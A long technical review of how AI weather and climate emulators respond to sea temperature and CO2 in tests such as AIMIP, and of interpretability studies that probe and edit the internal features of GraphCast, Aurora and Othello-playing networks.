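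Rising CO₂ warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere, which ozone loss has also cooled. The AIMIP emulators receive neither CO₂ nor ozone as an input, yet nearly all of them simulated stratospheric cooling. The exception was ACE2.1-ERA5, which also simulated little warming in the lower atmosphere.

The emulators probably cool the stratosphere because the sea warmed in the same years as the real stratosphere cooled, so a network could learn to associate the two. Slow drift in long runs could also cause the cooling. Running the emulators for 34 years with 1981 sea temperatures repeated every year would distinguish these explanations, because only drift would still cool the stratosphere.

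The quasi-biennial oscillation, in which winds in the stratosphere above the equator change from easterly to westerly and back about every 28 months, gives a cleaner test. Waves rising from below drive the cycle, and sea temperature does not set its timing. An emulator that receives only sea temperatures may produce a similar cycle, but it cannot determine whether the real winds were easterly or westerly in a given month.

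cBottle nevertheless matched the observed cycle almost perfectly from 1980 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.98. From 2015 to 2024 the correlation was −0.1. cBottle generates each weather map separately from the month's sea temperatures and the date, so it has no memory with which to carry a cycle forward. It must have identified the month from the sea temperatures and recalled the winds that went with it. No other AIMIP emulator produced a regular cycle.

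After removing the trend, Baxter and colleagues found that the same network's year-to-year correlation with ERA5 land temperature rose from 0.78 in the training years to 0.87 in the test years, so it had not simply memorised land temperature. But its land was on average 0.85 K too cold in the test years, compared with 0.04 K in the training years. Sea temperature largely determines how land temperature varies from year to year, so the network had a real relationship to learn, but it did not extend that relationship to a warmer sea.

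### Holding carbon dioxide fixed

ACE2-ERA5, the forerunner of ACE2.1-ERA5, takes CO₂ as an input, so researchers can test which input produces its warming. Baxter and colleagues ran it 37 times with observed sea temperatures and observed CO₂, then 37 times with the same sea temperatures but with CO₂ fixed at its average over the training years.

With CO₂ fixed, ACE2-ERA5's land warming disappeared and its tropical atmosphere hardly warmed at any height, so nearly all the warming had come from its response to CO₂. Physics-based models keep about two thirds of their land warming (0.60 of 0.90 K) when the sea warms but CO₂ stays fixed, because warmer seas send warmer, moister air over the land and increase the heat radiated down to it.

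The two comparisons differ in that the physics-based runs also fix aerosols and use pre-industrial levels, whereas ACE2-ERA5's CO₂ stayed near the middle of its recent range. ACE2-ERA5's training data also never combined the warm seas of 2014 with so little CO₂, so the model could have failed because the inputs were unlike its training data.

A parallel test removes much of this doubt because the right answer is known. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, examined a version of ACE2 trained on the output of SHiELD, a physics-based model, and ran both models with CO₂ fixed at its 1979 level. The emulator's global temperature rose by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, less than SHiELD's did. ACE2's developers, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), had already described its separate responses to sea temperature and CO₂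 as "not entirely realistic" in *ACE2*.

A test against the historical record alone would not have revealed this. In *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2*, Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) found that ACE2-ERA5 reproduced the warming of the northern middle latitudes, from the surface upwards, better than NeuralGCM or the physics-based models. This surprised them because NeuralGCM has a solver. The ablation suggests that ACE2-ERA5 may have done better because it had an input that rose in step with the warming, which NeuralGCM lacked.

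The misattribution did not affect the European summer winds. When CO₂ was fixed, ACE2-ERA5 kept 31% of the trend in their strength index, the same share as in the physics-based models.

### Omitted variables and shortcuts

A small regression shows how both errors arise. Let S be sea temperature and C the CO₂ concentration, each scaled to rise from 0 to 1 between 1981 and 2014, and let land temperature be

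T = aS + bC

In the physics-based models, a is 0.60 K and b, which here stands for all the gases and aerosols together, is 0.30 K.

If a network receives only S, its best fit to the record is T = 0.90 S, because C rose in step with S. This fit reproduces the trend, but its coefficient on S also includes the effect of C. If the sea warms twice as much while CO₂ stays the same, the network predicts 1.80 K of land warming instead of the correct 1.20 K. This is omitted-variable bias, and every AIMIP emulator is exposed to it.

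If the network receives both S and C, any coefficients a and b that add up to 0.90 K fit the trend equally well. ACE2-ERA5 behaves as though a were about 0 and b about 0.90 K. A negative a with b above 0.90 K would also fit, but the land would then cool when the sea warmed.

Year-to-year changes in sea temperature could in principle identify a. But the sea-temperature trend is small compared with the seasonal and yearly swings, while CO₂ rises smoothly, so CO₂ is the easier predictor of a smooth warming. Machine-learning researchers call such an input a shortcut, because it gives the right answers in training for a reason that does not hold elsewhere.

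### A uniformly warmer sea

AIMIP also asked for runs with the sea 2 K or 4 K warmer everywhere. Nobody has observed such a world, but physics-based models broadly agree that the air over the sea warms about as much as the water and that the land warms more. With 4 K added, NeuralGCM and DLESyM came fairly close to the physics-based model GFDL-CM4. The ArchesWeather emulators simulated warming everywhere, but no extra warming over land. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and MD-1.5 simulated too little warming over the sea and cooling over land.

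Part of the disagreement may come from what the emulators receive as "sea temperature" over land. cBottle fills the continents with a constant 290 K, which stays the same when the sea warms. DLESyM interpolates sea temperatures across the continents and adds the 4 K there too, so some of its land warming may come directly from its input. These differences do not explain all of the disagreement, since ArchesWeather also uses a constant and its land warms, while ACE2.1-ERA5 needs no filler and its land cools. A shortcut through CO₂ cannot cause that cooling, because the ACE2.1-ERA5 network never received CO₂.

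NeuralGCM has the most consistent results overall. All its runs followed ERA5's land temperature closely, and Baxter and colleagues judged its response to the sea the closest to that of the physics-based models. Its solver calculates how air moves from the laws of motion, so warmth from the sea reaches the land by the same process as in those models.

As in the shorter tests, much of NeuralGCM's success comes from its solver. The model takes no CO₂ input, so it cannot simulate the gas's direct effect. It follows ERA5's land warming from sea temperature alone, which may indicate omitted-variable bias, although its reasonable response to the 4 K test suggests that any such bias is modest. In the stratosphere, its equatorial winds vary strongly but without a regular period. Rucker and colleagues found that both NeuralGCM and ACE2-ERA5 underestimated the rise in the hottest day of the year in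 the US Southwest.

Short forecasts in a different climate are an easier test, because the starting state already contains the extra warmth. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) started weather emulators from simulated colder and warmer climates. The forecasts remained skilful, but some drifted back towards the present-day climate of the training data. A similar bias towards the training climate may already affect forecasts of today's weather. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) examined winter land temperatures in FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and ACE2, and Clark and colleagues cite it as evidence that models trained only on the past can run too cold.

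### Training data that separate the causes

Clark and colleagues repaired the confusion by changing the training data. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years while the sea warmed steadily by 1 K per year. Every 30 days, they set the CO₂ concentration at random to

X = 2ⁿ X₀, with n anywhere between −2 and 2

where X₀ was one, two or four times the level of 1997. Concentrations therefore ranged from a quarter of that level to 16 times it, with no relation to the sea.

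A network trained on 90 simulated years, a third of them from runs with random CO₂, matched SHiELD's pattern of warming with a typical error of 0.22 K when the sea was 4 K warmer. A control network, identical but trained on 90 years without those runs, improved on the older emulators but still got the response wrong, so the random CO₂ accounted for most of the improvement.

When CO₂ was suddenly quadrupled in SHiELD, the stratosphere took about 60 days to cool by about 7 K, and the air below warmed slowly with the sea. An older version of ACE2, trained only on climates that had already settled at a given CO₂ level, finished cooling its stratosphere in under 15 days. It shifted almost immediately to the climate that normally accompanies four times the CO₂, and its global rainfall fell by nearly 1 mm per day, about ten times too much. It had learned which climate goes with each CO₂ concentration,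 but not the processes that lead from one climate to the next. The network trained on the random runs followed SHiELD closely at every height, even without a constraint to conserve energy.

In one of four 1,000-year runs with that network, the stratosphere suddenly lost almost all its water in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 K in about eight years. The network also inherits SHiELD's errors.

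### Local patches of warm water

Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, changed sea surface temperature one patch at a time instead of uniformly. They warmed and cooled each of 109 overlapping patches by up to 2 K in separate 12-year runs of ACE2-ERA5, 2,616 simulated years in all, and measured the change in the energy that the planet loses to space.

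The resulting map resembled the average of five physics-based models, though with weaker effects. Warming the western tropical Pacific made the planet lose more energy, partly because it stabilises the air over the eastern Pacific and thickens the low clouds there. Warming the eastern Pacific directly thinned those clouds, and the planet lost less energy.

However, when Van Loon and colleagues used the map to calculate the effect of the sea's actual warming, the energy loss did not increase over the past century, although physics requires it to. ERA5 may be partly responsible, since it does not assimilate satellite measurements of this energy loss and gets its trend wrong. The method is also fragile, because the calculated history depends on whether the patches are warm or cold, in physics-based models too. ACE-FV3, an older emulator trained on simulations, had a poor map but a realistic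 history, probably because its errors cancelled.

Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, puts such tests on a general footing. Nobody can test every disturbance, but the effect of any small one follows from the response to brief pushes. Let R_kj(t) be the average change in variable k at time t after a unit push on variable j. A sustained force f then changes the average of x_k by

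δ⟨x_k(t)⟩ = Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ R_kj(τ) fⱼ(t − τ) dτ

An emulator that gets R right has the correct cause-and-effect links between its variables, at least for small disturbances.

Falasca tested neural networks on a system of three variables, with 10 million steps of training data. A network that received all three variables reproduced the system's normal behaviour and its response to pushes. Falasca then made two of the variables much faster and hid them. A network trained on the slow variable alone matched its normal distribution of values, but in its simulations the effect of a push faded too slowly. Averaging the data over ten steps before training removed most of the error.

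The record was long enough to rule out a lack of data as the cause of the failure. The hidden variables have a lasting influence on the slow one, and a model given only the slow variable's present value cannot represent this memory. Emulators of the real atmosphere lack many more variables, including soil moisture, aerosols and most cloud properties. Falasca therefore favours smaller models built for particular questions. The toy system doesn't show how large the errors are in a full emulator, where the hidden variables may matter more or less.

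### Learning from a single history

Clark and colleagues' remedy needs simulations run with different CO₂ levels, but ERA5 records only one history. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) tried to learn more from that history. During training they hid up to 20 of the network's 44 inputs at random, so that it could not rely too heavily on any one of them. They also expressed temperatures as differences from the global average surface temperature, which makes the predicted air temperature more likely to rise as the sea warms.

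Without masking, the network's warming trend for 2015–2024 was too small by 0.28 K per decade. Masking reduced this shortfall to 0.18 K per decade and almost removed the smaller shortfall in the training years. It also made the total amount of water vapour drift further from ERA5.

In November 2026, *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* reported that Ai2's newest version matches the near-surface temperature record more closely than ACE2-ERA5. But its runs vary too little from year to year, and the observed yearly averages often lie well outside the runs' spread, especially in unusually warm years. Repeating the 4 K test would show whether the closer fit comes from a better response to sea surface temperature.

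## What is represented inside GraphCast and other emulators

ACE2-ERA5 reproduced the observed warming of the land by relying on the wrong input, and researchers discovered this only by holding CO₂ fixed. Researchers can learn more directly how an emulator reaches its forecast by examining the intermediate numbers it computes. GraphCast has 512 of these numbers at each of its 40,962 mesh nodes, and each of its 16 rounds of message passing updates them all. The developers did not assign a meaning to any of them. If GraphCast represents a hurricane internally, researchers have to find which combination of numbers does so and then test whether the forecast depends on it.

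### Probes of Aurora

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a physical quantity from a network's internal values. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained probes on the output of Aurora's first stage, the encoder. The probes distinguished land from sea with 99.9% accuracy and detected 92–98% of the places where the air was unstable enough to favour thunderstorms. In Europe, they detected 95% of temperatures above the 75th percentile but only 80% of those above the 99th.

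These results are weak evidence about what Aurora has learned. The land-sea map and temperature are both inputs to the model, and the measure of instability is a simple combination of temperature and humidity at three levels. An encoder that only copied its inputs would therefore pass these tests. The data also cover only two and a half days in July 2024, so many of the cases are nearly identical.

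Principal component analysis finds, without labels, the directions along which a model's internal state varies most, where a direction is a fixed combination of the numbers in that state. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026) applied it to a small version of Aurora, using the weather over the United States in 2005. The main direction accounted for 24% of the variation and separated winter from summer, but 17 stormy days did not form a group distinct from 30 calm ones.

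They also traced Aurora's internal state over Europe during the Great Storm of 1987 back to the inputs that contributed most to it, which lay around the storm's centre and along its fronts. Blanking out the top 1% of points changed the forecast surface pressure 3.3 times as much, in squared error, as blanking out random points. But random points fall mostly in quiet weather, where there is less information to remove. A fairer comparison would blank out equally stormy points that the method had ranked low.

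Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, fitted the analysis to one region at a time in the small version of GraphCast. Around a trough over North America, the main direction in the last layer had opposite signs on the two sides, and it did the same at other troughs in the northern middle latitudes. A trough moving east lowers the heights ahead of it and raises those behind, so the pattern probably reflects the six-hour change GraphCast is about to output. Over the Sahel, the main direction followed near-surface humidity.

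Storms are small and rare, so they account for little of the total variation, and a method that ranks directions by variation can easily miss them. Finding them requires a method designed to detect infrequent patterns.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network needs to represent more kinds of pattern than it has numbers at each node, it can give each pattern its own direction, provided that few patterns occur in the same place at once. Suppose a node has two numbers and three patterns, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state (3, 0) is three units of the first pattern, and the state (3, 4) is five units of the third. The first number is 3 in both states, so it does not identify the pattern by itself.

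A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that searches for such directions. It rebuilds the state h of a node from a few entries in a long list of directions d₁, d₂, and so on:

z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

The matrix W gives every direction a score, and b is a constant offset. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make the rebuilt state ĥ as close as possible to h. A feature is a direction together with its score, and it is active at a node when its score there is above zero. Training uses no weather labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

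MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast's state after round 8 of 16. They ran GraphCast for one step from every six-hourly ERA5 map over 40 years, which gave 2.39 billion node states. Their main autoencoder had 4,096 features, with 32 active at each node. Allowing more active features made the rebuilt states more accurate, but features are easier to interpret when few are active at once. They also added a small term to the training objective to revive features that had been inactive for five million states.

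### A feature that follows tropical cyclones

MacMillan and Ouellette looked for a cyclone feature with the help of crowdsourced maps that mark where tropical cyclones occurred. For each feature they trained a probe whose only input was that feature's score. About one node in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, so a probe that never detected anything would be right 99.99% of the time. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines two measures:

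F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of flagged nodes that are in a cyclone. Recall (R) is the share of cyclone nodes that the probe flags. If cyclones cover 100 nodes and the probe flags 100, 48 of them correctly, then P, R and F1 are all 0.48.

The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48 on data from 2019–2021. It was active in every major ocean basin and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida and Typhoon Hagibis. The score understates how well the feature tracks cyclones, because they cover only about four mesh nodes on a typical map, and a feature that is off by one node loses much of its overlap.

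The best single number of the original 512 scored 0.01. The gap between this score and the autoencoder's shows that GraphCast spreads information about cyclones over many numbers, but it exaggerates the autoencoder's advantage. MacMillan and Ouellette trained the probes with equal total weight on cyclone nodes and all other nodes, so one missed cyclone node counted as much as 10,000 false alarms. A feature that is zero almost everywhere produces few false alarms even with this weighting, while a number that varies everywhere produces many. A probe that combined all 512 numbers would be a stronger baseline, because the autoencoder also computes its feature values from weighted sums of those numbers.

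The method worked less clearly for other kinds of weather. Several features followed atmospheric rivers, but a single original number also scored 0.30 on those, probably because atmospheric rivers stand out in the moisture field. For blocking, in which a stalled high diverts the jet stream, the best feature reached only 0.1. Meteorologists define blocking partly by how long it lasts, but GraphCast reads only two states six hours apart, so a feature that marks persistence may be of little use to it.

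### Sea ice and an untrained network

Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. GraphCast neither receives nor forecasts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from the atmosphere. This is plausible because winter air is much colder over ice than over open water, but they acknowledge that they show only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so a feature that responded to cold polar air, or to the time of year that GraphCast receives as an input, would follow the ice too. Years with unusually little ice would be a better test because the time of year cannot explain the shortfall.

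Many features had a daily or yearly cycle. One was active over deserts in the early morning, another over rainforests during the day, and another along the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Weather itself has these cycles, so even an untrained network will show them when it processes weather data. MacMillan and Ouellette checked this by training an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, but the strongest mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's strongest features looked much more like weather.

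They made this comparison by eye, using the 20 most active features of each network. Running the cyclone probe on the untrained network would measure more precisely how much of the 0.48 comes from training.

### Features tied to the mesh

Some features of the trained network corresponded to GraphCast's mesh rather than to the weather. Nodes in the mesh's coarser levels have more and longer connections than their neighbours, so their internal states can differ even in the same weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call these features spurious and potentially undesirable, but leave open whether they harm the forecast.

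Eleven months later, Gu and Last (2026) used the same autoencoder in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* to test how much such features matter. They first rotated the input atmosphere around the globe by five angles between 45° and 270°. A feature that responds to weather moves with it, while one tied to the mesh stays in place. Six features stayed in place at all five angles.

Removing one of the six features throughout a 48-hour forecast raised the global error in 500 hPa height by 1.5 m, or 19%. Removing a weather-independent feature of similar extent that was tied to land had almost no effect. Removing a feature associated with rotating winds changed the global error little but had a strong local effect. Removing some of the other mesh features also had less effect, especially those that covered fewer nodes.

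The 19% may overstate GraphCast's reliance on this feature. The feature is active at the same nodes in all weather, so the later rounds never received a state without it during training. Replacing its score with the long-term average would disturb them less than setting it to zero. Gu and Last suggest that these features might help carry local information across the globe, but in an initial test, removing one of them hardly changed the effect of strengthening a storm feature.

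GraphCast represents some quantities with no counterpart in the atmosphere, so a list of features with meteorological names would not fully explain how it makes a forecast. These quantities do not by themselves show that GraphCast lacks physics, because a numerical solver also stores the sizes of its grid cells and uses them in every step.

### Strengthening and weakening Hurricane Ida

A feature can track cyclones without influencing the forecast, so researchers also have to edit it to see whether the forecast changes. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) describes this kind of edit in networks that generate video. The researchers shifted the activations along a probe's direction and counted how often a ball that would have rolled left rolled right.

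MacMillan and Ouellette did the equivalent with the cyclone feature. After round 8, they multiplied its score at every node by 1 + γ and left everything else unchanged, including the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The edited state is therefore

h′ = h + γ z_f d_f

where z_f is the feature's score and d_f its direction. They started GraphCast at noon (UTC) on 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was beginning to strengthen rapidly. They ran seven ten-day forecasts, with γ equal to −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and repeated the edit at each of the 40 steps.

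Ida's maximum wind speed rose and its minimum pressure fell steadily as γ increased. The storm kept roughly the same track and weakened after landfall in every run except the one with γ = +0.5, where it intensified to an unphysical strength. The other tropical cyclones tested responded similarly.

They then checked the edited forecasts for mass continuity, hydrostatic balance and, around the eye, gradient-wind balance. The first two largely held. For moderate values of γ, the winds around the eye also stayed close to those implied by the pressure gradient, so the edit changed the depth of the low and the wind speed by matching amounts.

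### What a balanced forecast proves

The experiment shows that the feature influences the forecast, since changing it alone changes the predicted storm. It is much weaker evidence that GraphCast computes a storm by balancing forces.

The eight rounds and the decoder that follow the edit were trained to produce maps that resemble ERA5, so they may restore the balance even if the edit upsets it. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility, citing work on language models in which later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones. The rollout adds to the problem because, from the second step on, GraphCast's input already contains the altered storm. Measuring the balance after a single edited step, and again with the edit moved to the last round, would show how much the later rounds restore it.

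GraphCast could also have learned what a typical hurricane looks like at each strength, with the feature setting the strength. A moderate change to the feature would then produce another realistic hurricane, whose winds and pressures fit each other because they did in the training data. A large change would set a strength outside the range GraphCast learned, which would be consistent with the unphysical result at γ = +0.5. Moderate changes would have the same outcome if the network instead calculated wind from pressure or the reverse, so Ida's forecasts do not distinguish the two explanations.

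MacMillan and Ouellette also did not run a control edit of the same size in another direction, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to this feature and how much would have come from any edit of that size to the model's internal representation of the storm.

### Convection and rotation in seven storms

Gu and Last included such controls. They chose one feature that tends to be active where air rises strongly, which they associate with convection, and one that is active where the low-level winds rotate. They then edited each feature in forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening cyclones, within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position, at every step for 96 hours:

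z′ = z + (s − 1) max(z − z₀, 0)

Here z₀ is the feature's usual score at that place and season on days without a storm. Setting s to 0 removes the excess due to the storm, and setting it above 1 amplifies the excess.

Removing the excess made the typical storm 2.5 hPa shallower for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa shallower for the rotation feature. The effect was under 0.1 hPa for control features that are active about as often worldwide, but inside the storms these controls had only about 2% of the activity of the convection features, so the edit removed almost nothing. Changing the state by the same amount in random directions is a fairer control, but Gu and Last ran it only for the group of convection features.

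GraphCast usually forecasts such storms too weakly, so Gu and Last also tested whether amplifying the features improved the forecasts. With the best amplification strength for each storm, picked in hindsight, the error in the lowest pressure fell by a median of 51% for the convection feature and 42% for the rotation feature. Forecasters would not know the best strength in advance, so Gu and Last also chose each storm's amplification strength using the other six storms. They compared the result with a standard statistical correction that adds GraphCast's average error on those six storms.

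| Forecast | Median error in lowest pressure |
|---|---|
| GraphCast, unedited | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 hPa |
| Rotation feature amplified | 2.5 hPa |
| Statistical correction, no edit | 2.3 hPa |

The convection feature was unreliable because the best amount varied widely between storms. Tripling its excess cut the error for Hurricane Michael by 75% but raised the error for Typhoon Haiyan from 1.8 to 9.6 hPa. The rotation feature at triple strength improved the forecasts for all seven storms. The statistical correction did about as well, but Gu and Last gave it an advantage by fitting it only to rapidly strengthening storms. Unlike the edits, it changes only the reported pressure.

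All these errors are relative to ERA5, GraphCast's training data, in which the seven storms are more than 40 hPa weaker than in the best measurements. The edits therefore bring GraphCast closer to data that underestimate the storms' intensity.

The feature labels are also uncertain. Gu and Last assigned them from statistical associations with ERA5 and stress that the labels do not establish what a feature represents. Strong ascent and rotation both occur in a hurricane's core, so an edit to either feature might simply change how hurricane-like GraphCast's internal state is. Editing the convection feature in thunderstorms that do not rotate would help separate ascent from rotation.

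### Different autoencoders, different features

Feature 3243 belongs to one autoencoder, and training another from different random weights gives a different set of features. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by training five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers and comparing the features with 205 cyclones from 2018–2019.

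At layer 8, every autoencoder had a feature that followed cyclones. Its median F1, here calculated directly from the overlap between the feature's active nodes and the area of gale-force wind, ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Its lead over the next-best feature ranged from 0.03 to 0.31, so some autoencoders had one clear cyclone feature and others had several of similar quality. Information about cyclones therefore appears reproducibly, but whether a single feature captures it depends partly on the autoencoder.

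Liu and colleagues also estimated how many features share the information about each property of a storm. If feature j has a share pⱼ of the total score for a property, the effective number of features is

N = 1 / Σⱼ pⱼ²

which is 1 when one feature has the whole score and 10 when ten features have equal shares. For one layer-8 autoencoder, N was about 19 for the cyclone's position, 60 for the shape of its pressure field and 703 for its intensity. The last figure probably exaggerates the spread. A feature earned some credit for intensity whenever it did slightly better than a feature that was always zero, and hundreds of tiny scores add up to a large N.

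In each layer, they took the feature that best matched each cyclone's current position and checked whether it matched the position six hours later even better. It did so only from layer 8 onwards. For the shape of the pressure field, the switch came one layer later. This suggests that GraphCast moves its cyclones to their forecast positions around the middle of the network. The shift in position is small, since a cyclone moving at 5 m/s covers 108 km in six hours, about the distance between neighbouring mesh nodes.

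According to Liu and colleagues, Mathai and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result for atmospheric rivers, finding features in GraphCast that track the rivers' intensity and persist from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues did not edit the features in their own study, so they describe their results as showing that the features correspond to physical phenomena, not that the model uses them.

### Decoding the forecast layer by layer

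Another way to inspect the layers is to turn each one's state back into a weather map. Beylich and colleagues did this for GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. They could not simply pass an early state to the network's decoder, because the meaning of the internal numbers drifts from layer to layer. They therefore trained a translator for each layer, which maps its state Xᵢ to an estimate of the final state X_F:

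X_F ≈ Aᵢ Xᵢ + cᵢ

The matrix Aᵢ and the offset cᵢ are the same everywhere on the globe. Aurora and ArchesWeather change resolution partway through, so some of their layers need two or three translators in a row. The network's own decoder then turns the translated state into a map, which is roughly the forecast the network would give if it stopped at that layer.

The encoder and decoder produced a forecast even with every middle layer skipped. In GraphCast, for most variables, the forecast's error was 30–70% of the error from assuming the weather stays the same. Its pattern of six-hour change in 500 hPa height had a correlation of 0.82 with the full model's. Skipping the middle layers removes message passing, so the nodes cannot exchange information. But the encoder gathers data from around each node and receives two successive states, which may be enough to continue a wave along its recent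 path.

The following layers improved the forecast almost one by one, starting with the largest features. In GraphCast, the average wavelength of the changes to the height field fell from about 3,000 km at the start to about 560 km in the last layer. The other two networks also moved from coarse to fine, though less smoothly because their resolution changes between layers. A numerical solver divides the six hours into short steps and moves every scale forward at each one. GraphCast's 16 layers evidently work differently, since a rough six-hour forecast exists before the first of them.

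Beylich and colleagues also checked geostrophic balance in the decoded maps. At wavelengths above about 2,000 km, the ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind was 0.2 or less from the earliest layers onward in GraphCast and Aurora, while in ArchesWeather it fell from 0.3 to 0.2. At shorter wavelengths, the ratio fell by about 30% through the layers. They conclude that large-scale balance is intrinsic to the forecast rather than a late correction.

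For GraphCast and ArchesWeather, much of this balance may come from the input. Both networks forecast a change and add it to the current state, which is already balanced, and over six hours the change is small. A forecast of no change would pass the same test. ArchesWeather may start out further from balance because it adds a larger change, covering 24 hours. Aurora is a better test because it outputs the whole state. But its decoder learned to produce maps like those in the training data, and its translators learned to imitate the balanced final state, so the balance could come from either. Measuring the balance of the change added by each layer would reveal more than measuring the balance of the complete map.

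Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, propose that emulators solve physical equations, though perhaps not those of conventional models. They treat the internal state at each mesh point as the position of a particle in a space with many dimensions. In their account, the layers move these particles towards the minimum of a learned quantity similar to free energy. In support, they find that emulators with different architectures represent the atmosphere in similar ways, and that GraphCast and Aurora work from large scales to small ones.

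Beylich and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the second finding. Most of the atmosphere's variation is at large scales, so correcting those first reduces the error fastest. The similarity between emulators is also unsurprising because they learned from largely the same data. Testing the hypothesis requires a prediction that does not also follow from ordinary error reduction.

### The missing circuit

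A full account of how an emulator forecasts a storm would identify a circuit, the chain of features that links each layer to the next. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have traced such a circuit in an emulator. For a hurricane, the circuit might run from features for warm water, moist air and rotation, through a feature for the storm's growth, to the falling pressure. Researchers would test each link by editing one feature and checking that the next responds as the physics requires.

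*Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) studies a small emulator called SONNY with an autoencoder that learns a separate response curve for each feature. One feature was most active over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019. Adding that feature's direction to SONNY's internal state raised the average forecast temperature over Europe by up to 1.4 K, with increases of more than 3 K in parts of France and Spain. The height of the 500 hPa surface changed along with the temperature, as meteorologists expect in a heatwave under a stalled high.

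Cheon then describes a circuit in which one first-layer feature excites the heatwave feature and another inhibits it. The evidence is that their activity over 500 days correlated with that of the heatwave feature at 0.90 and −0.90. The seasons alone could produce such correlations, because features for warm and cold continents would rise and fall with them. Cheon edited the heatwave feature but neither of the two that supposedly drive it. Cheon also made that edit in the last main layer, with little of the network left to process it, so the result shows how SONNY turns its internal state into a map more than how it forecasts a heatwave.

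Gu and Last found that doubling a group of rotation features in Hurricane Ida raised the activity of MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone feature by 65% after 48 hours. The increase would have been 85% if GraphCast had received the real atmosphere at every step. Both sets of features come from the same layer, so the rotation features cannot affect the cyclone feature within a single pass. The effect must have come mainly through the forecast, as the edited storm grew stronger and became GraphCast's input at the next step.

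Tracing a circuit within a pass would require matching features across layers, but Liu and colleagues trained each layer's autoencoder independently, so the features of different layers do not correspond. Besides node states, GraphCast passes values for each of its 327,660 mesh connections from layer to layer. MacMillan and Ouellette left these out because storing them would take about ten times as much space.

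## The same question asked of board-game and planetary-orbit networks

Three years before the GraphCast edits, researchers made similar ones in a network trained on the board game Othello. Much of the general argument about world models relies on small artificial cases like this one, because the experimenters know the true state and the rules exactly.

### A board inside an Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model to continue lists of Othello moves. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap and flip at least one opposing disc. The network saw 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot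 explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data all games that began with one particular move of the four possible.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's top moves had an average of 0.12 errors per position after the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network could not have recalled such boards from training, so this is better evidence than GraphCast producing a realistic-looking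 hurricane after a moderate edit.

The probes needed two layers, because weighted sums of the activations failed on at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a weighted sum reached 99.6% accuracy once they labelled discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. A probe of an emulator could fail for the same reason if the emulator represents a quantity in a form that meteorologists do not use. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably has more than one way of choosing moves.

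### Taxi routes over an incoherent map

Choosing legal moves is a weak test of whether a network tracks the state of the board. In a game where players drop discs into a board of seven columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for two stricter tests. A network should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state (compression), and different continuations after histories that lead to different states (distinction).

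They applied both tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions between points on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and some from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
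|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | About 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

When there were no detours, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. But when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, it allowed different next turns in nine cases out of ten. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions included streets that run in impossible directions and cross over others.

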